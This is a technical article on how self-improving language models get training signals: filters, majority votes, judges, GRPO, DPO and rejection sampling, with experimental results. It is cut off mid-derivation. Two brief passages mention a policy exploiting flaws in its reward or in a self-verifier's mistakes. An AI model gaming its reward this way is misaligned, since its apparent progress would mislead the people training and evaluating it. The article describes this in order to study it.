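# Reward signals in self-improving language models: filtering and voting compared with explicit rewards

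## The self-improvement loop and the place of the signal in it

People usually improve a large language model at a task by giving it worked solutions to imitate or by rating its outputs. Self-improvement is the attempt to do without most of this human input. The model writes its own training material, an automatic procedure separates the better outputs from the worse, and training on the result gives a slightly different model, which writes the next batch. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for the interest in this approach. Expert-written data is expensive and hard to scale, and once a model matches its human supervisors in some domain, it may have little left to learn from their feedback. The survey's definition requires that nobody annotate or correct anything while the loop runs. It allows a teacher model or an automatic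 checker, and many of the methods the survey covers start from a file of correct answers.

### One turn of the loop

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with learning from rewards, the model being trained is called the policy. For a prompt $x$, the policy assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ to every possible response $y$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable weights. Each iteration of the loop starts by sampling several complete responses, called rollouts, from this distribution. Rollouts for the same prompt differ because the sampling is random. The loop then evaluates the rollouts, uses an optimisation algorithm to update $\theta$ based on the evaluation, and repeats with the new policy.

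In a self-improvement loop, each update to the model changes the distribution that the next batch of examples comes from. Self-Instruct, an early method for producing instruction data, also has a model generate examples and filters them, but it does so only once, from a fixed model, before a single round of training. Yang and colleagues therefore don't count it as a self-improvement loop.

Suppose the policy samples eight rollouts for a maths problem whose correct answer is 15. Each rollout is a stretch of reasoning that ends in a final answer. Four end in 12, three in 15 and one in 9. An answer key would show which three to encourage, but a loop without one can use only the eight texts and whatever the model can compute about them.

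### How a judgement changes the policy

The simplest update is supervised fine-tuning, the same procedure that teaches a model from human-written examples. It takes a set $B$ of prompts with responses and makes those responses more probable:

$$\max_\theta \sum_{(x,y)\in B} \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The model is trained to imitate every response in $B$ with equal weight. The formula has no term for marking a response as bad, so a judgement can affect training only beforehand, by keeping a rollout out of $B$.

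Policy-gradient methods do have such a slot. They move $\theta$ in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $J$ is the expected reward and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over rollouts. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction in weight space that makes $y$ more likely, and the advantage $A$ measures how much better $y$ was than the average rollout for that prompt. The update raises the probability of $y$ when $A$ is positive and lowers it when $A$ is negative.

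The formula also shows why training in a loop without a signal has no consistent direction. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the training that follows pretraining, uses the fact that a number which is the same for every response to a prompt adds nothing to this gradient on average, because the pushes towards different responses cancel. A training step on all eight rollouts above, weighted equally, would therefore leave the policy unchanged on average, though sampling noise could shift it in any single step. The training gets its direction from treating some rollouts differently from others.

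It remains to get a value for $A$. Older algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) train a second network, often as large as the policy, to predict the reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper way, group relative policy optimisation or GRPO, which samples $G$ rollouts for the same prompt and compares them with one another:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

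$A_i$ is the reward $r_i$ minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token (word or word fragment) in rollout $i$ receives the same $A_i$. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every $A_i$ is zero and the prompt contributes no learning signal. The *DeepSeekMath* runs used groups of 64.

Chasing a reward can drag a policy a long way from the broadly capable model it started as, and if the reward is flawed the policy may end up exploiting the flaw. A common safeguard charges for distance:

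$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, usually of the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new distribution has moved from it, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this KL penalty. The penalty is less widely used than it was, and Lambert reports that many training runs for reasoning models now omit it.

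Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, pursues the same penalised objective without needing a reward number at all. It works from pairs, a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$ to the same prompt, and minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls when the policy favours $y^+$ over $y^-$ more strongly than the reference does. Only the gap counts. As Lambert points out, the probabilities of both responses can drop during training, with the rejected one dropping faster.

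*DeepSeekMath* writes all of these updates as one gradient, a sum of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ terms. The methods differ in where the responses come from, what judges them, and the coefficient on each term. Fine-tuning on human examples uses a coefficient of 1 throughout. Fine-tuning on the rollouts that pass a test amounts to using a coefficient of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. GRPO's coefficients can also be negative. A filter is therefore a kind of reward that reinforces every passing response equally and cannot penalize a failing one.

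To test whether the loop has improved a model, researchers sample $k$ rollouts for each problem in a test set with known answers. The average accuracy of those rollouts is avg@k. The share of problems on which the most frequent of the $k$ answers is right is maj@k, and the share solved by at least one rollout is pass@k. Training can improve one of these measures without improving another. *DeepSeekMath* reports that reinforcement learning raised maj@k but not pass@k on two maths benchmarks, and interprets this as a sign that training made the model more reliable at giving correct answers it could already produce, rather than adding new ability.

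### Implicit and explicit signals

Yang and colleagues sort self-improvement methods by how they use the reward. An implicit reward only determines which rollouts are kept as training data, and the optimiser never receives it. STaR and LMSI both use implicit rewards. STaR keeps the reasoning that led to a correct answer and fine-tunes on it, while LMSI keeps the reasoning whose answer agrees with a majority vote among the rollouts.

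An explicit reward feeds into the training objective, and the survey distinguishes four forms. Binary rewards mark success or failure. They are used in Self-Challenging, where one role sets tasks for another to carry out, and in *SeRL*, by Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025). Scalar rewards are scores. In SIRLC the model grades its own answers and PPO trains on the grades, while in ReST-MCTS* a separately trained model scores the intermediate reasoning steps. Ordinal rewards are rankings. A self-rewarding language model rates its own responses and pairs high-rated with low-rated ones for DPO, while ScPO builds pairs by preferring answers that recur across rollouts. Probability-based rewards are likelihoods or degrees of confidence. The survey puts only two methods in this group, SPPO and RSPO, and in both the policy plays against an opponent.

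The survey's definitions separate implicit from explicit rewards by how a judgement enters training, but its table of reward types does not apply this distinction consistently. The table lists STaR as implicit, although STaR checks every answer against a key and the survey's account of reward sources describes it as assigning binary rewards. That classification is defensible because the check only selects data, but by the same reasoning Self-Challenging should also be implicit. The table instead lists Self-Challenging under explicit binary rewards, even though the survey's pseudocode for the loop gives it as the example of a filter and another table lists its update as supervised fine-tuning. ReST-MCTS* also updates by supervised fine-tuning, yet it appears under explicit scalar rewards.

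The survey classifies majority voting least consistently. Voting is its first example of an implicit reward, but among the methods that rely on voting, it lists LMSI as implicit, SeRL as binary and ScPO as ordinal. In SeRL, the policy samples several responses, and the training code gives each one a reward of 1 if its answer matches the most frequent answer and 0 if it does not. *TTVS* (2026) computes its reward in the same way. This calculation uses no answer key, yet Yang and colleagues place SeRL under "verification", next to STaR, as a method that compares answers with a known correct solution. The 0 and 1 may have misled them, since checking answers against a known solution produces rewards in the same form.

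Where the judgement comes from is a separate question from how it enters training. It may come from an answer key, a vote, a judge (a language model that assesses responses) or the model's own confidence. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), a paper on voting as a substitute for verification, lists a family of rewards that use confidence or entropy (how spread out the model's predictions are). The judgement can enter training by selecting data, or as a number, a ranking or a probability.

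The source of a signal does not determine how it is used. An answer key can select the training data, as in STaR. It can also supply a reward of 0 or 1 to GRPO, as it did for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, or rank a correct response above an incorrect one for DPO, as in Iterative RPO. A judge can be used in just as many ways. SELF, for example, uses it as a filter, with the model's own critiques determining which revised answers stay in the training data.

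| Source of the judgement | Selection | Number | Order | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | STaR | DeepSeek-R1 | Iterative RPO | – |
| Vote | LMSI | SeRL | ScPO | – |
| Judge | SELF | SIRLC | Self-rewarding models | SPPO |
| Model's own confidence | – | Confidence and entropy rewards | – | – |

A dash means only that none of the methods above fits that cell. The last column is also the least clearly defined, because GRPO uses a probability as it would any other number. Some methods ask a judge whether an answer is correct and use the probability of the word "Yes" as the reward. Another survey, *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), calls that reward a scalar.

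Wu also distinguishes explicit from implicit rewards differently. Wu calls a reward implicit when its source takes no part in the fine-tuning and its judgments are reflected only in the composition of the data. By this definition, DPO, fine-tuning on filtered samples, self-rewarding models and ScPO all use implicit rewards. A self-rewarding model is therefore explicit in one survey and implicit in the other. Both classifications are accurate, because the judge produces a score, but the training code keeps only the order and gives DPO a pair.

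A third usage of "implicit reward" comes from the theory of DPO and does not involve filtering. It refers to the quantity $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ in the DPO loss, which behaves like a reward. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) uses the term in this sense. It compares explicit and implicit reward models that share their training data, loss function and underlying language model, and differ only in how they compute a reward from that language model.

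The least confusing way to classify signals is only by where they enter training. A signal is implicit if it only decides which rollouts stay in the data, and it is an explicit reward if it enters the objective, whether as a binary value, a score, a ranking or a probability. By this rule, STaR is implicit and SeRL is explicit. Self-Challenging and ReST-MCTS* move to the implicit group if the survey describes their updates correctly.

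This distinction matters when interpreting experiments. With a 1.3-billion-parameter model, *DeepSeekMath* found that GRPO beat fine-tuning on correct rollouts, even when those rollouts were sampled from the current policy throughout training, and credited GRPO's graded and negative coefficients. But the filter used a rule that checked the final answer, while GRPO used scores from a reward model trained on the rule's judgments. Both the source of the signal and the way it entered training changed, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

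Fang and colleagues come closer to varying one thing at a time. Two of their baselines used the same 7,500 training problems and the same answer key. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, started at 47.6% on MATH-500, a benchmark of mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 or 1 raised its score to 49.7%. Iterative RPO, which used the key to build preference pairs, lowered it to 44.0% after one round and 42.5% after three. The two baselines also differ in their loss, because Iterative RPO adds a likelihood term that Fang and colleagues suspect of causing overfitting. They also trained the model with a 0/1 reward based on a vote instead of the key, using problems it had generated from 500 seed examples. It scored 48.6% after one round and 52.6% after three. On the larger Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, which started at 74.2%, the final ranking was the same but the gaps were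 much smaller, with 75.8% for the vote, 74.8% for the key with a 0/1 reward and 72.8% for the key with pairs.

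## Testing beforehand whether the model can supply its own signal

In experiments by Fang and colleagues, a model trained on its own votes scored slightly higher than one trained on an answer key. The votes contain no information that the model lacks, so the usual explanation is that training makes it easier for the model to use knowledge that rarely shows up in ordinary samples.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, attribute the effect to the fact that computing the probability of an existing response is easy, while finding the most probable response can be hard. Finding it is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for every model. A model can therefore rank finished responses with little computation even when it seldom produces the one it would rank highest.

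### Sharpening and its precondition

Huang and colleagues define sharpening as any process that moves a model towards responses with a high self-reward, which is a score computed from the model alone. The score could come from the model acting as a judge or from a measure of its confidence. Their theory uses the simplest choice, the log-probability $\log\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)$ that the starting model assigns to the whole response.

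One way to sharpen is to sample $N$ rollouts per prompt, keep the one with the highest self-reward and fine-tune on it. This works only if the best response is in the sample. If its probability is $q$, it appears at least once with probability $1-(1-q)^N$. With 50 rollouts, that is 92% when $q$ is 1 in 20, but only 0.5% when $q$ is 1 in 10,000.

Huang and colleagues summarise this requirement in a coverage coefficient:

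$$C_{\text{cov}}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^\star(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

Here $y^\star(x)$ is the response with the highest self-reward. They prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples from the starting model and evaluates probabilities needs a number of samples proportional to $C_{\text{cov}}$. Because $C_{\text{cov}}$ is an average over prompts, a few hard prompts can dominate it. If the best response has probability 0.5 on 99 prompts and one in a million on the hundredth, $C_{\text{cov}}$ is about 10,000. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual responses can sometimes avoid this scaling, but proving this requires further assumptions about the model.

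The theorem is about reaching the response that the model scores highest, but that response may still be wrong. The evidence that higher-scoring responses are more likely to be correct is empirical. On the MATH benchmark, correct responses from the small model Phi-3.5-Mini tended to have higher probability than incorrect ones. Across six tasks and seven models, choosing the most probable of 50 samples often beat greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step.

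### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define a quantity that shows how much a model's own checking is worth on a given task. Let $w(x,y)$ be the weight that the check gives to a response, for example 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Reweighting the policy by the check gives a new distribution, $\pi^{w}(y\mid x)\propto\pi(y\mid x)\,w(x,y)$. The generation-verification gap is

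$$\text{gap}(\pi)=J(\pi^{w})-J(\pi)$$

where $J$ now stands for true performance, such as average accuracy. For a filter, the gap is the accuracy of the rollouts that pass minus the accuracy of all rollouts. In the earlier example of eight rollouts, a check that kept four, including all three correct ones, would raise accuracy from 37.5% to 75%, a gap of 37.5 points. A check unrelated to correctness would have a gap of about zero.

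The gap also bounds what one round of training can deliver:

$$J(\pi_{t+1})-J(\pi_t)\ \ge\ \text{gap}(\pi_t)-\varepsilon_{\text{update}}$$

The term $\varepsilon_{\text{update}}$ is the error the trained model makes in imitating the filtered data. Measured accuracy can also rise by more than the gap. This happened in two of Song and colleagues' models because fine-tuning taught them the answer format the benchmark required. Measuring the gap directly separates this effect from any benefit of checking.

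Song and colleagues sampled 128 responses per prompt and had the same model assess each one. The results varied greatly by model and task:

- On mathematics problems, the gap was zero or negative under nearly all checking methods for small models such as Qwen-1.5 0.5B and for Llama-2 7B, although they solved some of the problems.
- On trivia questions, the gap stayed below one point for every Qwen-2 model up to 72 billion parameters. A model that has not learned a fact can neither produce it nor recognise it.
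- On 4-by-4 sudoku, only the largest models had a substantial gap. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of puzzles and had a gap of 17 points, while the 7B model's gap was about zero.

The sudoku result shows that a particular model can be unable to check a task that is easy to check in principle. A model's skill at solving problems is also an unreliable guide to its skill at checking solutions. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training a model to generate better solutions did not improve its verification to match. Song and colleagues worked mainly with base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, and a smaller repeat on instruction-tuned models gave noisier results. Their figures are therefore a poor guide to any other model, and the gap needs to be measured again for each model and task.

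### How the checker limits the gain

When Song and colleagues repeated the loop on grade-school maths problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, offer a simple mathematical model of this slowdown. Let $U_s$ be the average negative log-probability of a single sampled response, and $U_v$ the same quantity for a response that the model selects from $N$ candidates with the help of its own scores. Lower values count as greater capability. Sun and colleagues assume that the difference between them drives both down:

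$$\frac{dU_s}{dt}=-\alpha E,\qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt}=-\beta E,\qquad E\approx k\,(U_s-U_v)-b$$

with $\alpha>\beta$, so that solving improves faster than checking. Progress slows exponentially and stops when $E$ reaches zero, which leaves the solver at

$$U_s(\infty)=U_v(\infty)+\frac{b}{k}$$

If training does not improve the checker ($\beta=0$), the solver ends within $b/k$ of the checker's starting level. If training improves the checker, the limit moves too, but the solver never overtakes it.

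The equations explain more than 90% of the variation in Phi-4-mini's measured curves over ten epochs. But $U_s$ and $U_v$ measure confidence, and both also fall when a model becomes more confident in its wrong answers. The equations therefore predict the ceiling without proving that accuracy can never exceed the checker's.

Experiments that measure accuracy support the same conclusion. Sun and colleagues replaced some of the model's selected responses with answers from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3, in four combinations of model and dataset. In three, the replacements made the selected answers more accurate at the start, and the trained model finished 0.1 to 3.4 points ahead of plain self-improvement. In the fourth, they made the selected answers less accurate, and the trained model finished 0.8 points behind. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) changes the filter in code generation while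 keeping the optimiser fixed, and attributes the difference in gains to the filter's precision, the share of accepted programs that are correct.

Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, measured how much less a model improves with an imperfect checker, using logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars. Gemma 3 4B started at 31.0%. One round of DPO raised it to 40.7% with pairs it labelled itself and to 46.6% with exact labels. A second round, starting from the self-labelled model, reached at most 43.3% with its own labels and 53.2% with exact ones. The 1B model, which started at 7.8%, gained only 0.6 points from its own labels. The 12B model came within a point of the score from training on exact labels when it could revise its answers over several turns of its own feedback.

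Over many rounds, a checker's systematic errors may matter more than its strictness. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) proves, for a simplified setting, that a model repeatedly retrained on filtered data converges to the checker's centre of knowledge. A stricter filter only changes how fast it converges. The supporting experiments used linear regression and a small image model, so the theorem's relevance to language models is still a conjecture.

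### Checks on a small labelled sample

Most of these conditions can be measured before training starts. The first question is whether an exact checker exists, because one would remove the need to trust the model's judgement. Tests can check a program, a proof assistant such as Lean can check every step of a formal proof, and arithmetic can confirm a numerical solution. Even an antiderivative that is hard to find is easy to test numerically at a few points. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, finds that demonstrated self-improvement is strongest with formal checkers, weaker with learned judges and weakest with signals such as confidence and self-consistency, though it presents this as a qualitative pattern. An exact check still covers only what someone has specified, so an incorrect program can pass every test in a weak test suite.

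Without an exact checker, a few hundred problems with known answers are enough for a useful test. For majority voting, the comparison to make is between avg@k and maj@k. A vote keeps only rollouts with the same final answer, so the kept rollouts for a problem are either all right or all wrong, and their average accuracy across problems is maj@k. The generation-verification gap of a vote is therefore

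$$\text{gap}_{\text{vote}}=\text{maj@}k-\text{avg@}k$$

In the eight-rollout example, the vote picks the wrong answer, 12, and the gap on that problem is −37.5 points. Voting is promising only if problems where the correct answer leads without being unanimous outweigh problems like this one. A small gap may be noise, since with 200 problems and a maj@k near 50%, the standard error of maj@k alone is about 3.5 points. Computing pass@k also helps, because a value close to avg@k means that choosing among the rollouts can improve accuracy only slightly.

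An average can hide which votes are reliable, so the next step is to group the problems by vote share, the fraction of rollouts that agree with the majority, and calculate the majority answer's accuracy in each group. The initial majority matters because training can reinforce it even when it is wrong. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that training on votes drives the majority answer's probability to 1 if that answer stays the same and each update makes it more probable. They also trained a model on 25 maths problems, one at a time, with a reward for confidence. On 22 of them, the model only became surer of its initial answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

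If accuracy rises steeply with vote share, requiring a minimum share will remove many wrong labels. Qi and colleagues similarly asked the model several times whether a response was correct, and found that its verdicts were more accurate when they required more agreement. But stricter thresholds did not produce better training. In the second round, accuracy was 42.4% with an 80% agreement threshold and 43.3% with a 60% threshold. The stricter threshold discards more data, which may have offset the benefit of cleaner labels.

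Tasks without a single right answer need a different version of the test. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3 models write several stories for a prompt, compare them in pairs and select the one that won most often. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, served as the reference judge and preferred the selected stories to single draws more than half the time, even with only two candidates. The advantage grew with the number of candidates and was larger for the 8B model than for the 4B one. The test takes few resources, but its result is only as good as the reference judge, and a sample of human ratings would be a sounder reference.

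### A short trial run: the Model Collapse Step

Measurements taken before training leave much of a model's response to it unexplained. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) finds that a group of such measurements captures only a minority of the predictable changes on individual problems. He et al. therefore propose a brief training run as a test. Training on self-generated rewards tends to raise accuracy at first and lower it later, and they use the time until accuracy collapses to measure how well the model's confidence matches correctness.

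The procedure is to train the model with GRPO on majority-vote rewards and track reward accuracy, the share of rollouts for which the vote reward equals the gold reward. In the eight-rollout example, the vote wrongly rewards the four rollouts ending in 12 and wrongly gives 0 to the three ending in 15. Only the rollout ending in 9 receives the right reward, so reward accuracy is 1 in 8. The Model Collapse Step is the training step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. When a vote is right, every reward for that problem is right, so accuracy below 1% means that the vote is wrong on almost every problem and that hardly any rollouts give an answer other than the majority answer or the correct one.

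He and colleagues applied the test to seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families. They compared the results with each model's gain on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, after one pass through about 17,000 problems with gold rewards. The models collapsed at steps 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195. Those that collapsed later tended to gain more, and they describe the correlation as strong. With only seven models, in two widely separated groups, the result is better evidence that the test can tell a poor candidate from a good one than that it can rank two similar models.

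The collapse step also predicted the gains better than the difference between pass@256 and pass@1 did. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) finds that a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally goes with a higher pass@k afterwards. The two findings are compatible, because a model can start and finish with a high pass@k without gaining much.

The trial runs used 5.6 times fewer tokens than training all seven models on gold rewards would. At 7,000 tokens per response and eight responses per prompt, training on gold rewards takes 6.66 billion tokens, while the trial runs lasted 662 steps in total and took 1.19 billion. He et al. shortened the trial runs by using very small mini-batches, which brought on collapse sooner but left the ranking of the models fairly stable.

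They also say that the test needs no ground-truth labels. The training needs none, but they define reward accuracy by comparing votes with gold rewards, so measuring it requires answers for at least a sample of the prompts. The test also predicts how much a model will gain from gold rewards, not from its own votes. Model size complicates the comparison further, because Qwen3-4B-Base collapsed sooner than the smaller Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

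### Letting the model check its own answers

A model that does badly with one self-generated signal may do better with another. He and colleagues tested this on Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. They trained the 1.7B and 4B Qwen3 base models on 4,000 puzzles and validated them on 1,000 others. One reward was the model's judgment of whether its expression was correct. Another, based on entropy, was the average log-probability of the response's tokens, which favors confident responses. For reference, they also trained with an exact arithmetic check as the reward.

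Both models reached higher validation accuracy with self-verification than with the entropy reward. Verdict accuracy dropped around step 200, as the policy began to exploit the checker's mistakes, then recovered and settled above 50%. True performance rose throughout. He and colleagues class self-verification as an external reward because checking an expression is easier than finding one. But the verdict still comes from the model and can be wrong, unlike the result of the exact arithmetic check.

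The 1.7B base model learned only with the more detailed of two verification prompts. The less detailed prompt listed four conditions and asked for a verdict of true or false. The more detailed one told the model not to look for its own solution, to reject empty or malformed expressions at once, and then to check the numbers, the operators and the result in turn. The instruction-tuned model of the same size succeeded with both prompts. It started above 60% accuracy, already higher than the base model's final score, and rose to more than 80%.

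## Rejection sampling: keeping the good outputs and training on them

In the Countdown experiment, the model's true-or-false verdicts entered GRPO as rewards. The same verdicts could have selected training data instead, which is how rejection sampling uses a signal. One round works as follows:

1. Sample $N$ rollouts for each prompt from the current policy.
2. Apply a test to every rollout and discard the failures.
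3. Remove near-duplicates and, if necessary, limit how many rollouts each prompt contributes.
4. Fine-tune a model on the remaining rollouts, starting either from the original weights or from the current ones.

The new model then supplies the rollouts for the next round.

For the maths problem whose answer is 15, filtering with an answer key keeps three of the eight rollouts and discards the four that end in 12 and the one that ends in 9. If two of the three correct rollouts contain the same calculation, removing duplicates leaves two training examples. If none of the eight had ended in 15, the problem would have added no examples to that round's training data.

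### Early versions, 2022–2023

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) starts with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and prompts it with about ten worked examples to get it to write out its reasoning. The model attempts each problem once, with little randomness in its sampling, and STaR keeps the reasoning if the answer matches the key. It then fine-tunes the original GPT-J on the kept reasoning, and the fine-tuned model attempts the problems again.

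This loop stalls once the model stops solving new problems, because failed problems add no training data. STaR therefore has the model try each failed problem again with the correct answer in the prompt as a hint. If the new reasoning ends in that answer, STaR adds the reasoning to the training data without the hint.

On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-choice questions about everyday situations, GPT-J scored 36.6% with prompting alone and 60.0% after fine-tuning on only the answers. STaR reached 68.8% without the hint and 72.5% with it, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned GPT-3 about 30 times larger. The hint also sped up learning to add. With it, accuracy on two-digit sums rose from less than 1% to 32% after one round. The hint mattered much less on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, where STaR scored 10.1% without it and 10.7% with it. It yielded usable reasoning for only 0.5% of the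 training problems in that set.

A model that sees the answer while writing its reasoning may justify the answer without deriving it. In some of STaR's CommonsenseQA reasoning, the model merely asserted that its choice had the property the question asked for. Wang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL*, study a related kind of hint, in which the model sees the first part of a correct reference solution and writes the rest. A longer opening makes success more likely, but it also puts more text into the training example that the model would not have written.

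Their analysis reduces this trade-off to a product, $d\,S$, where $d$ is the probability that the model completes the solution correctly in its own way and $S$ is the negative log-probability of the part of the reference it has not seen. Up to a small bounded term, a larger product means the example lies closer to the model's own correct rollouts. The product is near zero when the opening reveals almost everything, because $S$ is tiny, and when it reveals nothing about a very hard problem, because $d$ is tiny. Wang and colleagues used the method to make use of GRPO groups in which every rollout had failed. Across five maths benchmarks, it gave the highest overall pass@12 of the methods they compared, 67.3% for Qwen3-4B and 70.0% for Qwen3-8B.

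Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) introduced the name rejection-sampling fine-tuning in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* and sampled far more solutions per question than STaR. They first fine-tuned LLaMA models on GSM8K's human-written solutions and used them to sample 100 solutions for each training question. They discarded any solution with a wrong answer or a faulty calculation and kept one for each distinct list of equations. They then fine-tuned the pretrained model on the human and generated solutions together.

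LLaMA-7B scored 41.7% after this procedure, compared with 35.9% after training on the human solutions alone. LLaMA-13B rose from 43.0% to 49.1%, but the 33B model barely changed, going from 54.6% to 54.5%. The 33B model solved the training questions 89 times out of 100 on average but produced only 2.8 distinct solutions per question, compared with about 5.3 for the 7B model. Pooling the solutions of four models raised LLaMA-7B to 49.3%. Some of those solutions came from 13B models, so the 7B model was partly learning from stronger models.

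RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning), also from 2023, replaces the answer key with a reward model, a network trained on human preferences to score responses. In each round, RAFT samples several responses per prompt, keeps the highest-scoring one and fine-tunes the current model on it. Every prompt therefore contributes an example, even when all its responses are poor. RAFT later served as the filtering baseline in comparisons with GRPO.

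Google DeepMind's ReST-EM, introduced at the end of 2023, returned to pass-or-fail tests. It sampled 32 solutions per maths problem and 64 per programming problem, kept at most ten passing solutions per problem, and fine-tuned on them, starting from the base model in each round. Later rounds kept improving results in maths, but most of the gain in programming came from the first round.

| Method | Rollouts per prompt | Test | Kept per prompt | Weights at the start of training |
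|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 1, plus 1 with a hint after a failure | Final answer | 1 | Original model |
| Yuan and colleagues | Up to 100 | Final answer and calculations | 1 per list of equations | Pretrained model |
| RAFT | Several | Highest score from a reward model | 1 | Current model |
| ReST-EM | 32 or 64 | Final answer or program tests | Up to 10 | Base model |

### Choosing the settings

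Sampling many rollouts mainly helps with hard prompts, where a small sample may contain no success. On prompts the model already solves, extra rollouts mostly repeat earlier solutions. For LLaMA-7B, Yuan and colleagues counted 2.9 distinct solutions per question with 25 samples, 3.9 with 50 and 5.3 with 100. Three samples per question were enough for a gain of about two points.

Drawing more samples also makes it more likely that a lucky guess passes the filter. A model that guesses at random on a five-choice question is right one time in five, so at least one of eight guesses is right 83% of the time. The reasoning attached to that guess then enters the training data as a good example. Zelikman and colleagues warn that this undermines STaR on tasks where guesses often succeed, such as yes-or-no questions.

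Temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is, involves a similar risk. A higher temperature yields more varied solutions, but Zelikman and colleagues found that 0.5 or 0.7 consistently produced worse models than their low setting. More of the sampled solutions reached the right answer through wrong reasoning, and on addition problems the written working became nonsense. Yuan and colleagues used 0.7 successfully. The extra randomness was probably safer for them because they had first trained their models on human solutions and their test checked the calculations as well as the answer. For their 33B model, raising the temperature to 1.0 increased the number of distinct solutions from 2.8 to 4.8, while the number of correct ones fell only from 89 to 82.

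Errors in the acceptance test affect the trained model, because fine-tuning gives a wrongly accepted rollout the same weight as a sound one. Checking intermediate steps removes some rollouts that succeeded by luck, but it may also discard correct solutions written in an unusual form.

Removing duplicates saves training time and has little effect on accuracy. LLaMA-7B produced 53 correct solutions per question, of which about five were distinct. When Yuan and colleagues trained on all the correct solutions, the results were similar to those from training on only the distinct ones, though slightly worse for three of four models. They counted solutions as distinct even if they had the same equations in a different order, so that the model would learn that the order can change.

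Capping the number of correct rollouts kept per prompt addresses a different imbalance, in which easy prompts get more weight than hard ones because they tend to yield more correct responses (*Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude*, 2025). With 32 rollouts per prompt, a pass rate of 90% gives about 29 training examples and a pass rate of 5% gives fewer than two, so the easy prompt has 18 times the weight. A cap of four brings the ratio below three, but the trainer discards correct rollouts that it has already used compute to generate.

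Zelikman and colleagues restarted from the original model in every round to avoid overfitting. Restarting keeps side effects of training from accumulating in the weights across rounds, but errors in the model's outputs can still pass to the next round through the data. Continuing from the current model instead needs less training per round and keeps the model being trained close to the policy that generated the examples.

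In either case, many passes over one batch can make a model's outputs less varied. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned two models for about ten passes over a set of long maths solutions and saw entropy fall markedly after each pass. The solutions were not the models' own rollouts, but a fall in entropy would directly harm a self-improvement loop, since the next round depends on varied samples.

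Drawing new samples from the model between rounds also protects abilities outside the training task. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions with four methods. Two of them, GRPO and an update that used only correct rollouts, sampled from the current model. The other two used fixed external data, one with negative examples and one without. The models trained on their own samples lost similarly little of their earlier skills, and both models trained on external data lost more. In this experiment, the source of the examples affected forgetting more than the use of negative examples did.

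### The objective behind a filter

Although a filter never passes a reward value to the optimiser, it does have an objective. Let $a(x,y)$ be 1 if the test accepts a response and 0 if it does not. The policy's pass rate on a prompt is

$$p_\theta(x)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,a(x,y)$$

and the accepted rollouts follow the same reweighted distribution as in the generation-verification gap, with $a$ as the weight:

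$$q(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,a(x,y)}{p_\theta(x)}$$

Supervised fine-tuning on samples from $q$ has the average gradient

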